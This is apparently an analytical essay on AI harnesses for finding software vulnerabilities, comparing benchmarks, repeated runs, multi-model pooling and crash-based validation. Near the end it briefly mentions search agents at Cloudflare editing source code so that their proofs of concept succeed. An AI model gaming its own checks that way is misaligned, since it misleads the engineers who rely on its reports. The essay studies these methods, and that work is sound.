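| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 partial, 7 secondary | 1 full, 7 partial |

The models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 tries when given whole files, and in 67 of 80 when given only the function. The second figure overstates their ability, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. Still, most of those answers also explained part of the bug, which suggests that the models could understand much of the code when given only the relevant part.

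Semgrep concludes that none of the five models could find the two bugs "without extremely revealing hints". Its results support that for whole files, but the conclusion is too strong for the test that showed models only the FreeBSD function. Semgrep reports that all three frontier models identified the nature of the bug in that test. None of the models got a full score, probably because that required stating the 400-byte limit or the size of the overflow, and the limit is not in the function.

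Semgrep, which sells a scanner that could do the first step, recommends using conventional scanning to pick out suspicious code and then having a model examine it. In this experiment, the researchers already knew which function to pick, so the results show how much a correct choice helps, but not how often a scanner would make one. Semgrep also reports no tests on harmless or patched functions. The prompt told the models that there was a vulnerability to find, and a model that always reported one would have been right that one existed.

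### Letting the model divide the file

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test closer to how a harness works. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. The model first planned its search and split the file into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could open any other file in the project to check a suspected bug.

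One agent's prompt assigned it chunk 30 of 42 in the FreeBSD file and told it to focus on lines 1158 to 1215, which contain the vulnerable function. Vidoc Security explains that the model under test had chosen the line ranges itself in the planning step, rather than being given them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD bug in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug in all three, but GPT-5.4 never found it.

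The researchers also tried three other projects. Both models found a flaw in the encryption library Botan that let a forged certificate pass as a trusted one. Neither fully explained the FFmpeg slice-number bug or a certificate flaw in another library, wolfSSL. In the closest attempt on wolfSSL, the model found a missing check in the right place but described the danger as a wrong length. The real problem was that the code could accept an unsuitable algorithm.

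This shows that a person doesn't have to find the function first. But the researchers chose the files, because Anthropic had already said where the bugs were. The Botan prompt also named a second file the agent could consult, and Vidoc Security doesn't explain where that suggestion came from. It also doesn't say how many false reports came from the other chunks.

Splitting files this finely also takes many agents. Fort's *System Over Model* lists the FreeBSD file at 1,653 lines and the whole kernel source at about 7.5 million. At 42 agents per 1,653 lines, covering the kernel would take about 190,000 agents. If one in a hundred made a false report, people would have about 1,900 false reports to check.

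### Why the tests disagree

AISLE's OpenBSD prompt mentioned wraparound, the part of the bug that models were most likely to miss. Semgrep's run-by-run results divide the bug into three parts marked b, w and n, presumably for the missing bound, the wraparound and the null pointer. When the models saw the function without a hint, they mentioned the wraparound in only 4 of 40 tries and the missing bound in 32. A model can still fail with the hint, as DeepSeek R1's answer to AISLE shows.

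The amount of code matters too, partly because a larger file contains more places that look suspicious. David and Gervais, at University College London, gave three models the whole file for each of six bugs linked to Mythos Preview. Each model had tools for reading the source and made three attempts per bug, without hints about the cause. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD bug in all three attempts, a Claude model found it once, and Kimi K2 never found it. No model found the OpenBSD bug. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so its result is weak evidence about newer Claude models.

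Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD bug every time in AISLE's test and earned an A− on the OpenBSD one. With whole files it found neither, although it reported more candidates across the six tasks than either other model. David and Gervais say the most common failure was settling early on another plausible bug in the file. Semgrep's results fit this explanation. In seven of eight tries on the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function but led with a different bug.

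Those seven answers also show how much the score depends on what counts as a hit. A secondary finding may be enough if the harness passes every candidate to a checking step, but a harness that keeps only the main finding will miss the bug. Differences in scoring also make GPT-5.4's OpenBSD results look contradictory. Vidoc Security counted zero successes in three runs. Semgrep gave the model partial credit in all eight tries with the function alone, even though it never mentioned the wraparound and so hadn't explained the whole bug there either.

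Semgrep scored some answers mechanically, and one DeepSeek R1 answer got a full score because it contained the right keywords, even though it concluded that the code was safe. *DREA* (2026), a study of vulnerability detection across whole repositories, found that even correct detections had flawed explanations 26–55% of the time. David and Gervais scored more strictly than Semgrep, checking every answer by hand and requiring the right location, cause and trigger, as well as a plausible impact.

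With so few tries, luck could account for some of the differences. A model that finds a bug only 37% of the time would still find it in three out of three tries about once in 20 sets. But luck is a poor explanation for Opus 4.6's results on the OpenBSD bug, which it missed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tries and found in all three of Vidoc Security's runs. Even the single success rate that best fits both results would produce them together only about once in 600 times. The different set-up is a more likely explanation, but Vidoc's used more computing as well as smaller pieces of code, because each run had a separate agent for every chunk.

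### Can the harness find the right piece?

Fort concluded from AISLE's test that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a company's lasting advantage comes from its harness and the security expertise built into it. In Fort's view, recognising a flaw is only one of the tasks in an audit. If cheap models are good enough at it, a company can run them on all the code and make up for their weaker reasoning with wider coverage.

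Fort also argues that no model is best at every task. AISLE gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable to injection but discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified the program as safe, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b, which had given the best OpenBSD answer, rated it critically vulnerable. This is some evidence against relying on a single model, but the program comes from a well-known set of exercises that Fort thinks large models were almost certainly trained on.

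The main objection is that AISLE had removed most of the search before the models started. Semgrep compares giving a model a precise description of the bug to "pulling the needle out of the haystack". *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) had made a similar criticism of earlier research in January, arguing that tests on code extracted around known fixes can't measure how many false reports a method would produce on a real project.

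Fort accepted part of this in the original post, calling the models' results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But Fort also argued that a good harness, including Anthropic's, isolates code for the model, so giving a model a single function is a fair test of one step of the process.

That answer works for some of the help AISLE gave. A harness can show a model every function in turn, so it will reach the vulnerable one without knowing where it is. Following the function's callers can also reveal that a length comes from the network. The wraparound hint is harder to justify, because AISLE knew the bug when it wrote the prompt. A harness could prompt the model to check for wraparound wherever the code compares numbers, much as Cloudflare's harness assigns agents to different classes of attack. But it would have to do the same for many other kinds of mistake,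 which would mean more searches and more false reports.

To test the reply, Fort built nano-analyzer, a simple harness that doesn't isolate functions. A model first writes a briefing on each file, including where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. In another call, the model searches the whole file for bugs, using a prompt with worked examples of common ones. It then checks the findings over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the project for relevant text.

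Fort ran six models in this harness, three times each, on the complete FreeBSD file. They found the bug in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported no such bug in 17 of 18 runs on the patched version. GPT-OSS-20b improved most on the patched code, from 0 of 3 correct with the function alone to 3 of 3 in the harness, but its detection of the real bug fell from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3. GPT-5.4 found the bug in all three runs, whereas in Semgrep's whole-file test it had named the right function in only 2 of 8 tries. The samples are small, but they suggest that a briefing, a more specific prompt and a checking step can partly make up for not isolating the function.

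This makes AISLE's reply convincing for the FreeBSD bug, though Fort knew which bug the harness had to find. Fort also ran the harness on the whole FreeBSD kernel and reported new bugs, some of which maintainers confirmed. That is better evidence that it can work without a known bug to look for. False reports are still a problem. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar found that they buried the FreeBSD bug when two open models searched about 50 files. Fort scanned the OpenBSD kernel too but doesn't claim to have found the SACK bug, so AISLE's reply remains untested on the harder of the two bugs.

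In a later comment, Fort argued from AISLE's field results instead. After Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in the file-transfer tool curl, AISLE found six that it had missed. Fort credited cheaper models "purposefully finetuned for the task" along with a good harness. Fine-tuning is extra training that changes the model, so if it contributed to the result, part of the advantage came from the model and not just the system around it.

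Other tests suggest that finding the right code is still difficult. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gave agents a whole repository and a general description of a type of weakness, then asked which files contained it. The best agent scored 0.229 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 means naming exactly the right files. De Wachter and colleagues tested a harness in which pattern-matching tools choose candidate functions and a model ranks them. Across 75 known vulnerabilities, the function that developers had fixed ranked among the repository's top 25 in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as in a random ordering of the same candidates. The researchers attribute most of the limit on recall to the pattern-matching tools, since the model can't rank a function it never receives.

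Even a short file that contains a bug may not give a model enough information to find it. The smallest file in David and Gervais's test had 518 lines and came from the Linux kernel's code for locks, which programs use to take turns with shared data. One of its functions let two locks carry different settings, which could make the kernel use memory it had already released. All three models missed the bug in all three attempts. The harm occurs in other parts of the kernel that rely on those settings, so a harness that showed a model only this function would have left out the code that makes the bug dangerous.

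## What does more compute buy: more files read, more runs or more models?

If a harness can't reliably pick out the right code, it can have a model read the whole codebase. An operator could instead use the extra compute to repeat the search, bring in other models or let one agent work for longer. The best choice depends on why a flaw has gone unnoticed. Repeating the search won't find a flaw in a file the harness never opens, and a model that can't recognise the flaw will miss it even if it reads every file.

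### Reading every file

Fort's nano-analyzer is a single Python program of about 1,700 lines that reads code but never runs it. Its three stages (briefing, search and checking) involve no agent loop, so the model doesn't choose what to look at next. The harness can work on many files at once because it doesn't have to finish one before starting another.

Fort ran it on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, for every stage. Each file took about a minute and the whole scan took ten hours, which implies that it processed nearly 60 files at a time. Hundreds of candidates passed the checking stage, but the small model made many mistakes in checking them. Fort therefore sorted the candidates by confidence score and reviewed only the top 30 to 40, with help from coding assistants.

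Some of them were real. The scan flagged a function in the same NFS code as the bug that Mythos Preview had found. The function lacked a fix from 2017 and had a race condition, in which two operations overlap at the wrong moment, that could make it write outside its memory. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed the missing fix. The scan also found a memory error in networking code that was about 26 years old. Fort reproduced the error with AddressSanitizer, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating it when AISLE published the results. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real, or how many real bugs were further down the list, so we can't calculate the scan's precision or recall.

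Fort's test on the FreeBSD file was part of a small benchmark that included two other bugs:

| Model | FreeBSD bug found by Mythos Preview | Same file after the fix, no false report | 26-year-old FreeBSD bug | OpenSSL bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
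| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These bugs are probably easier than average. GPT-5.4 nano had already found the 26-year-old bug in the kernel scan, so it's not surprising that larger models could find it too. The OpenSSL bug comes from a set of 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had discovered earlier. The harness reliably detected only a handful of them, and Fort chose the one it detected most reliably. Some of the others were not found by any model. Fort expects nano-analyzer to fall short of AISLE's full OpenSSL results and to miss many of the more complex logic bugs that the company has found.

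Revelio, a harness from the University of California, Berkeley, also reads every file but uses a stronger model to test what it finds. In *Revelio*, Hou, Wang and colleagues describe how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examines each file and suggests possible vulnerabilities. After some filtering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tries to prove the remaining ones by writing an input, running the program on it and revising the input until a sanitizer reports an error. The input has to arrive through an interface that an outsider could reach, because it is fairly easy to trigger a sanitizer error by calling internal functions in ways the program never would.

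The team tested Revelio on nine projects picked at random from those that Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes continuously. The scans took about an hour per project and 24,000 model calls in total, and produced 19 potential vulnerabilities. The team confirmed 14 as security issues by hand and requested five CVEs, which the maintainers confirmed. Two of the flaws had been there for almost ten years. According to the write-up's subtitle, the harness is as important as the model, but the team reports only one harness with one pair of models, so the results can't establish that. They do show that a cheap model's guesses can be useful when a later stage can reject the wrong ones.

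*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes a controlled comparison using 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and 2,457 bugs of all kinds, in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to audit each whole project in one session, it stopped early, reported only 65 findings across all 20 projects, and found 0.9% of the bugs. Dividing the files among 740 sessions with a minimal prompt raised this to 5.8%, and adding detailed instructions, a description of the project and a call graph raised it to 7.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the agent look at every part of the code.

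An autonomous agent can also use a lot of compute and still miss the right file. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security code review, describes a vulnerability that an agent called Strix missed after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A simpler harness with a local model went through the project file by file and found the flaw every time. Almost all the models recognised it once they reached the relevant file. This is only one flaw, and the file-by-file scan used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix.

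Other flaws are harder to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven models search 12 Windows components for bugs. The agents had no source code, only the compiled programs and tools for reading and running them. A bug counted only if it caused a crash that the benchmark could reproduce. Together, the models found bugs in 154 functions. GLM 5.3 inspected at least 113 of these but reported bugs in only 13, while Claude Opus 5 inspected 90 and reported bugs in 52. Across the 84 searches, the number of functions an agent inspected was practically uncorrelated with the number of bugs it found (−0.04).

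Compiled code is harder to read than source code, so these results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary audits. But they weaken Fort's argument that wide coverage can make up for weaker reasoning. That argument holds for flaws that a cheap model has some chance of recognising.

### Repeating the same search

If that chance is small, the obvious remedy is to try again. Suppose each run has a probability p of reporting a particular flaw. It misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, k runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

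1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.05, one run has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. Twenty runs have a 64% chance, because 0.95^20 is about 0.36, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. The first 20 runs add 64 percentage points and the next 40 add only 31, but under the formula the chance keeps approaching 100% as runs are added.

That promise depends on p being above zero. If the harness never shows the model the missing length check, or the model doesn't know that a certain operation is dangerous, then p may be zero and 60 runs are no better than one. Studies usually report an average over many flaws, which hides this. In the invented example below, one run finds 5% of the flaws on average in both columns:

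| Runs | Every flaw has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% |

Putting the average into the formula gives too high an answer whenever some flaws are harder to find than others, even if none are impossible to find. In the tests by Paina and colleagues, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the known bugs in an average run. The formula would predict 58% for five runs combined, but the five runs found 26.7%.

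Some shared blind spots come from the harness's ordinary code, which behaves the same way every time. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that an optional scan limit in the open-source harness OpenAnt drops the lower-ranked code without notifying the operator. It also reports that DeepSec compares new findings with stored ones by type and title. If a bug returns after somebody has marked it as fixed, DeepSec treats the new report as a duplicate and keeps the old status, so the bug doesn't appear in the results however often the model finds it.

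An audit can also miss bugs because the harness never selects the code that contains them. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. The harness used fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in the code, which GPT-5 mini then judged. The rules picked the same 30,594 places every time, while the number of final findings varied from 125 to 147. Extra runs can correct a mistaken judgement about one of those places, but they can't add a place that the rules don't cover.

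Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices, which is why Anthropic's April harness gave each agent a different file. In a game-writing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the project the same name.

Even so, a few repeats usually help. AISLE's *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered in eight open-source projects. Each model made four passes in a harness modelled on nano-analyzer, and the harness was told which files to examine. Four passes found 12 to 20 more of the vulnerabilities than one pass, depending on the model. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the four found together. A statistical analysis also showed that passes on the same vulnerability gave more similar results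 than independent runs would.

This test still measures only how reliably a harness can find a known flaw again. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a better measure of discovery is the time and compute needed to reach a useful finding without guidance. AISLE also chose 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found, so the set leaves out the flaws that such systems can't find.

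In their October 2026 study, Galea Curmi and Wilde chose a production codebase whose vulnerabilities weren't public and ran DeepSec on it twice with each of 24 combinations of model and agent software. To compare each combination's two runs, they divided the number of confirmed security flaws that both runs found by the number that at least one found. This overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 across combinations.

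If two runs find the same number of flaws and have an overlap of J, each finds (1 + J)/2 of their combined total. Even with an overlap of 0.35, each run finds about 68% of that total, and with an overlap of 0.83 it finds about 92%. These figures are close to the range of 68% to 91% that Galea Curmi and Wilde measured, in which a second run increased the number of flaws found by about 10% to 47%.

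### Keeping every report or taking a vote

Repeated runs also produce more false reports, so the operator has to decide which reports to keep. Keeping every report finds the most real flaws, but the operator can remove the most false reports by keeping only the flaws that most runs reported.

For example, suppose a codebase has 10 real flaws, each with a 30% chance of appearing in a run's report. Suppose there are also 200 harmless places that the model might mistake for a flaw, each with a 10% chance. With independent runs, the expected results are:

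| Reports kept | Real flaws | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from one run | 3.0 | 20.0 | 13% | 30% |
| Anything reported in five runs | 8.3 | 81.9 | 9% | 83% |
| Anything reported in at least three of the five | 1.6 | 1.7 | 49% | 16% |

The vote removes nearly all the false reports, but it also removes more than four-fifths of the real flaws. More runs wouldn't solve this, because with enough of them a majority vote keeps only the findings that are more likely than not to appear in each run. The Kerberos flaw that o3 found in 8 of 100 runs would almost certainly lose the vote, even though a person reading all the reports would have seen it eight times.

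In PROBE, keeping every report from five Muse Spark runs raised recall from 15.9% to 26.7%. The best single run with any model reached 20.8% and cost more than the five runs together. Keeping only the reports that appeared in all ten GPT-5.6 Luna runs raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%. Precision was low because Paina and colleagues counted a report as correct only if it matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, though a panel of models judged about 85% of the reports to be real bugs. Requiring agreement between runs helped select the bugs that maintainers had fixed, but it would have discarded many other real ones.

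The security company Snyk found a similar pattern in small JavaScript applications. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times on each of ten applications and compared the reports with those of a scanner that Snyk sells. Of a configuration's findings that the scanner also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of its other findings, half appeared in only one run.

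How often a report recurs across runs doesn't reliably show whether it is real. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an outsider could inject commands into a database query, but the function in question only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported a SQL injection that the scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real. A vote across runs would have accepted both reports. Repeating a run reduces random mistakes, but if the model consistently misreads the code, more runs make the mistake look more certain.

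Voting is therefore a poor substitute for an oracle. If the harness can test candidates with little compute, keeping every report and using the test to reject the false ones makes more sense. If a person has to review everything, the number of runs that reported a candidate can still help them decide what to read first.

### Combining different models

Another way to avoid repeating the same mistakes is to use a different model. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, 48 runs found 265 distinct security root causes. The researchers had each one checked by a model from a different family and, where they could, by a proof of concept. GLM-5.3 found the most, 160 (60.4%) over its two runs. Thirty-eight of the root causes (14.3%) were each found by only one of the 24 configurations.

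Other runs in the study turned up 65 confirmed findings beyond the 265 flaws, though these include bugs that don't affect security. So GLM-5.3 probably found less than 60.4% of all the real flaws in the code.

The GLM-5.3 results also show why repeating a single model can give false reassurance. GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 flaws per run and 160 in total across two runs, so 82 appeared in both. Each run found about 68% of what the other had found. If the runs were independent and every flaw were equally easy to find, each run would also have found about 68% of all the flaws in the code, and the code would have about 180. But the other models' results show that it had at least 265. Many of those flaws must have been much harder for GLM-5.3 to find than the ones it reported, and comparing its two runs gave no sign of them.

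This doesn't show that an operator should always add models instead of runs, because 24 configurations used far more compute than one. Simecek and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Four passes with GPT-5.6 Luna, their strongest model, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities. One pass with each of the four leading models found only slightly more, 68 on average. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 at about half the cost of Luna's four. Much of the benefit therefore came from being able to afford more passes.

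PentesterLab (2026) also describes a test by the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. As in the other tests, it also left more reports to check.

Different models miss many of the same bugs. Paina and colleagues counted how many of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs found each known bug, then checked whether other models found it. Other models found a bug 87% of the time if all nine runs had found it, but only 5% of the time if none had. Adding another model can still be worthwhile when the first misses many bugs, because even 5% of them can be a lot.

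In AISLE's test, all ten models missed the same 11 vulnerabilities, even after each model made four passes with a briefing on the code. Nine of these were in C, and Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence for such flaws often lies outside the files the model sees. If so, another model would probably miss them too, and the harness would have to supply more of the surrounding code.

### Letting one search run longer

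A harness can give one agent a larger budget instead of starting more runs. In a harness that Provos describes on the APNIC Blog, one agent directs the investigation by reading a journal of everything done so far, and sends other agents to study the code or test a hypothesis. The directing agent never reads the source code itself. The other agents start with empty context windows and get what they need from files on disk, so the investigation can continue long after a single agent would have filled its context window.

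One investigation of a moderately sized codebase uses about 10 million tokens with Claude Opus or Sonnet. Five investigations with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, averaged 27 million tokens each because the model needed more attempts to reach the same conclusion. Reading the 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel once would take about 60 million tokens, at the eight tokens per line in Heelan's experiment. Provos reports that the harness found previously unknown vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four open-source projects, but withholds most details until the maintainers have dealt with them.

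The best measurements of larger token budgets come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

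If each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by a similar amount, hard tasks need far more tokens than easy ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

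Beyond a certain budget, it is better to start a new run than to continue the current one. The researchers found that the cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, first fell and then rose as the budget for each attempt grew. Few attempts succeed with a very small budget, while a very large one spends more money on agents that have already made a fatal mistake or are pursuing an approach that won't work. A harness could use past runs to estimate which budget gives the lowest cost per success, stop agents when they reach it, and spend the remaining money on new runs.

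A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget. AISI measured the longest cyber tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Extra compute helped most where the agent could check its own work. On a set of healthcare questions, which offer little such feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

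Applying these figures directly to code audits is risky because AISI's tasks were narrow exercises with a known solution. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper on the later tests, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. An audit for memory errors is similar, because the agent can keep trying inputs until the sanitizer reports a crash. But an agent looking for a missing permission check may have no reliable way to tell whether it has succeeded, so extra tokens might produce only longer arguments for the same mistake.

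### When searches stop finding new flaws

An audit differs from an exercise in another way, since there is no single answer after which the agent can stop. Kim and colleagues measured what happens when agents keep going. Each agent had 3 million output tokens for each of the 12 Windows components and had to report as many different bugs as it could. The table gives the number of new bugs across all components in each third of the budget:

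| Model | First million tokens | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Grok 4.7 kept submitting reports as it found fewer bugs. It submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports in the three periods, so its precision fell from 100% to 50% and then 8%. An operator who judged the model by its early reports would have trusted the later ones far too much.

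GPT-6 Sol found 43 bugs in its last million tokens per component, more than Grok 4.7 found in all three million. Most of GPT-6 Sol's bugs were in three components that process disk images, so the late increase may partly reflect a few places with an unusual number of flaws. But both models searched the same software, so many bugs remained when Grok 4.7 stopped finding new ones, and the lack of new findings was due more to the model than to the code. The advice to repeat a scan until new findings become rare therefore needs caution, because findings can become rare while many bugs remain.

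When Anthropic let 45 agents search 15 open-source projects together, they also found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, reaching 266 over 27 million tokens. The agents all used Mythos Preview and had the same instructions, but they could share ideas on a forum, build tools for each other and choose where to look. In another test, agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 over 6.5 million tokens. A separate agent, not the projects' maintainers, judged which of the group's findings were new and valid.

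The comparison exaggerates the benefit of cooperation. About half of the group's findings were outside the directories that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability, so the group's freedom to look elsewhere explains much of the difference. The group also found only 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, despite using four times as many tokens.

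These results fit how Paina and colleagues describe repeated runs in PROBE. The same core of bugs keeps turning up, along with a practically endless supply of rare findings that each appear in few runs. On average, only 57% of what one GPT-5.6 Luna run reported also appeared in another. An audit can therefore keep producing new reports long after it has found most of what the model is good at finding, with each new report taking more compute than the last.

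*Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) looks for the same slowdown across the whole Linux kernel over several years. It examines how often people discover defects in code of a given age. Code written years ago doesn't get worse, so a rise in its discovery rate mostly reflects better detection. The expected share of defects found by a given time is modeled as 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative search intensity up to then. This is the continuous version of the repeated-run formula, and it also implies that if search intensity stays constant, discoveries eventually decline because fewer defects are left.

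That decline hadn't appeared in the 2026 data. Discoveries were still increasing, and exponential growth, steady growth and a curve that soon levels off all fitted about equally well. By the end of 2027, the three would imply discovery rates of about 25, 8 and 5 times the earlier baseline, respectively. If the rate does level off, it could be because the old defects are running out or because people have reached the limit of what they can search or fix.

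New code adds flaws in the meantime. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models undiscovered flaws as a pool that searching drains and development refills. Discovery eventually empties the pool if nobody changes the software, but if development continues, the pool levels off only when people find or remove flaws as fast as they introduce them. An audit that has stopped finding anything will therefore have new code to search after the next release.

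## How does a harness separate real bugs from false reports?

More searching produces more candidate bugs, and because most files in a codebase are harmless, false reports can far outnumber real ones even when the error rate is low. Suppose a project has 35,000 files, about as many as Fort scanned in the FreeBSD kernel, and 50 of them contain a real bug. If a model reports two-thirds of those 50 and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other files, it produces about 33 real reports and 350 false ones. Someone checking them by hand would read about a dozen reports for each real bug.

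Now add a filter that keeps 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones:

| Illustrative numbers | Search alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 33 | 30 |
| False reports | 350 | 17 |
| Precision | 9% | 63% |
| Recall | 67% | 60% |

This filter is 18 times as likely to keep a real report as a false one, so it raises the number of real reports per false one from about 0.1 to 1.7. A second filter with the same rates would leave 27 real reports and one false one, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If both filters misread the same code for the same reason, the second would add little.

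Precision also depends on how many files have bugs. With 5 buggy files instead of 50, the same search and filter would leave 3 real reports and 17 false ones, a precision of 15%. A harness can therefore be less precise on software that experts have already audited thoroughly than on neglected software.

Galea Curmi and Wilde grade the evidence for a finding on a scale from 0 to 5. A model's raw report is level 0. It reaches level 1 if the same model still classifies it as a flaw after a second reading, and level 2 if a different model fails to refute it. Level 3 requires a working proof of concept, and level 4 requires one that works on the vulnerable code but not on the patched version. Level 5 requires the maintainer's confirmation or a CVE. Stricter checks let fewer false reports through, but they can also reject real flaws that are hard to prove.

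### Crashes

The strongest automatic check is a crash under a sanitizer. Anthropic's team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and Carlini and colleagues report that every one was real. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the model, but a crash is easy for Firefox's developers to reproduce. If the reports were independent, 112 real bugs out of 112 would still be compatible with a false-report rate of up to about 2.6%.

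This check is strong because it doesn't rely on the model's analysis of the code. If a model wrongly reports that a length check is missing, the program will reject the overlong input and keep running. A model may also explain a bug badly and still produce an input that proves the bug exists.

A harness that requires a crash misses every memory error it can't trigger. To prove the FFmpeg flaw, for example, an agent had to build a video frame with 65,536 slices. An agent that noticed the colliding numbers but couldn't build the video couldn't have produced a crash. A crash also doesn't show that a bug matters, so Anthropic's harness has another agent judge whether it does.

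### Flaws that don't cause a crash

Using memory after releasing it is a bug in any program, so one sanitizer can check for it in all of them. But if a shop's software shows invoice 1042 to a customer, that is a bug only if the invoice belongs to someone else and the shop hasn't given the customer permission to see it. The same request would be fine from the shop's accountant. A general-purpose tool can't tell these cases apart without knowing the shop's rules, which may not be in the code.

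Carlini and colleagues describe logic flaws as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. They say their near-perfect check is not available for these flaws. They also say Mythos Preview reliably works out what code is meant to do, for example that a login function should admit only authorised users, but they give no error rate.

A test for the invoice flaw therefore has to combine a rule with an observation. Running the program shows that one customer received another's invoice. The rule forbidding this comes from a model, the project's notes or a person. If the rule is wrong, the test will succeed even though the report is false. Even a correct rule may not be enough to confirm the bug. Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that a maintainer may have accepted the risk, or may block the attack with network settings that don't appear in the source code.

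Flaws of this kind can make up much of what an audit finds. The codebase in the study is a gateway that passes requests to language models. Of its 265 confirmed security flaws, 68 let users get around a policy and 55 let them influence where the gateway sent requests. A sanitizer would not have flagged either kind.

### Other proofs of concept

Without a crash to look for, the harness has to decide what a successful test proves. Jones describes several ways a successful test can mislead at Cloudflare, besides agents editing the source code. One is a test that passes by definition, such as one showing that a function for running commands runs commands. Another is an attack that works but gains the attacker nothing, because it requires the same privileges it is supposed to provide.

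The order of the fields in Cloudflare's report form forces search agents to state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses before they can file a report. Another safeguard is to rerun the test after applying a patch. The command-running test would give the same result before and after any sensible patch, so it would never reach level 4 on Galea Curmi and Wilde's scale.

Running the program can also confirm a bug that a reader of the code would dismiss. Carlini and colleagues say that from the source code alone, they might have expected a standard compiler protection to make the FreeBSD overflow harmless. Testing showed that the protection didn't cover the vulnerable function.

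But a missing proof is weak evidence that a report is false. The wish list kept by Cloudflare's agents, for example, includes a request for a FreeBSD virtual machine to finish confirming a proof of concept. A harness that discards every report without a proof will also discard real flaws that it lacks the equipment to prove.

Of Cloudflare's 20,799 raw candidates, 12,057 (58%) passed validation. The rest included duplicates, findings sent elsewhere and plausible ones that still needed reproducing by hand, so not all of them were false. Findings from another harness brought the pool to 13,841. The system then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 reports that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong repository, which left 7,245 for engineers to act on. These are the company's own figures, and Jones doesn't say how many of the 7,245 turned out to be real.

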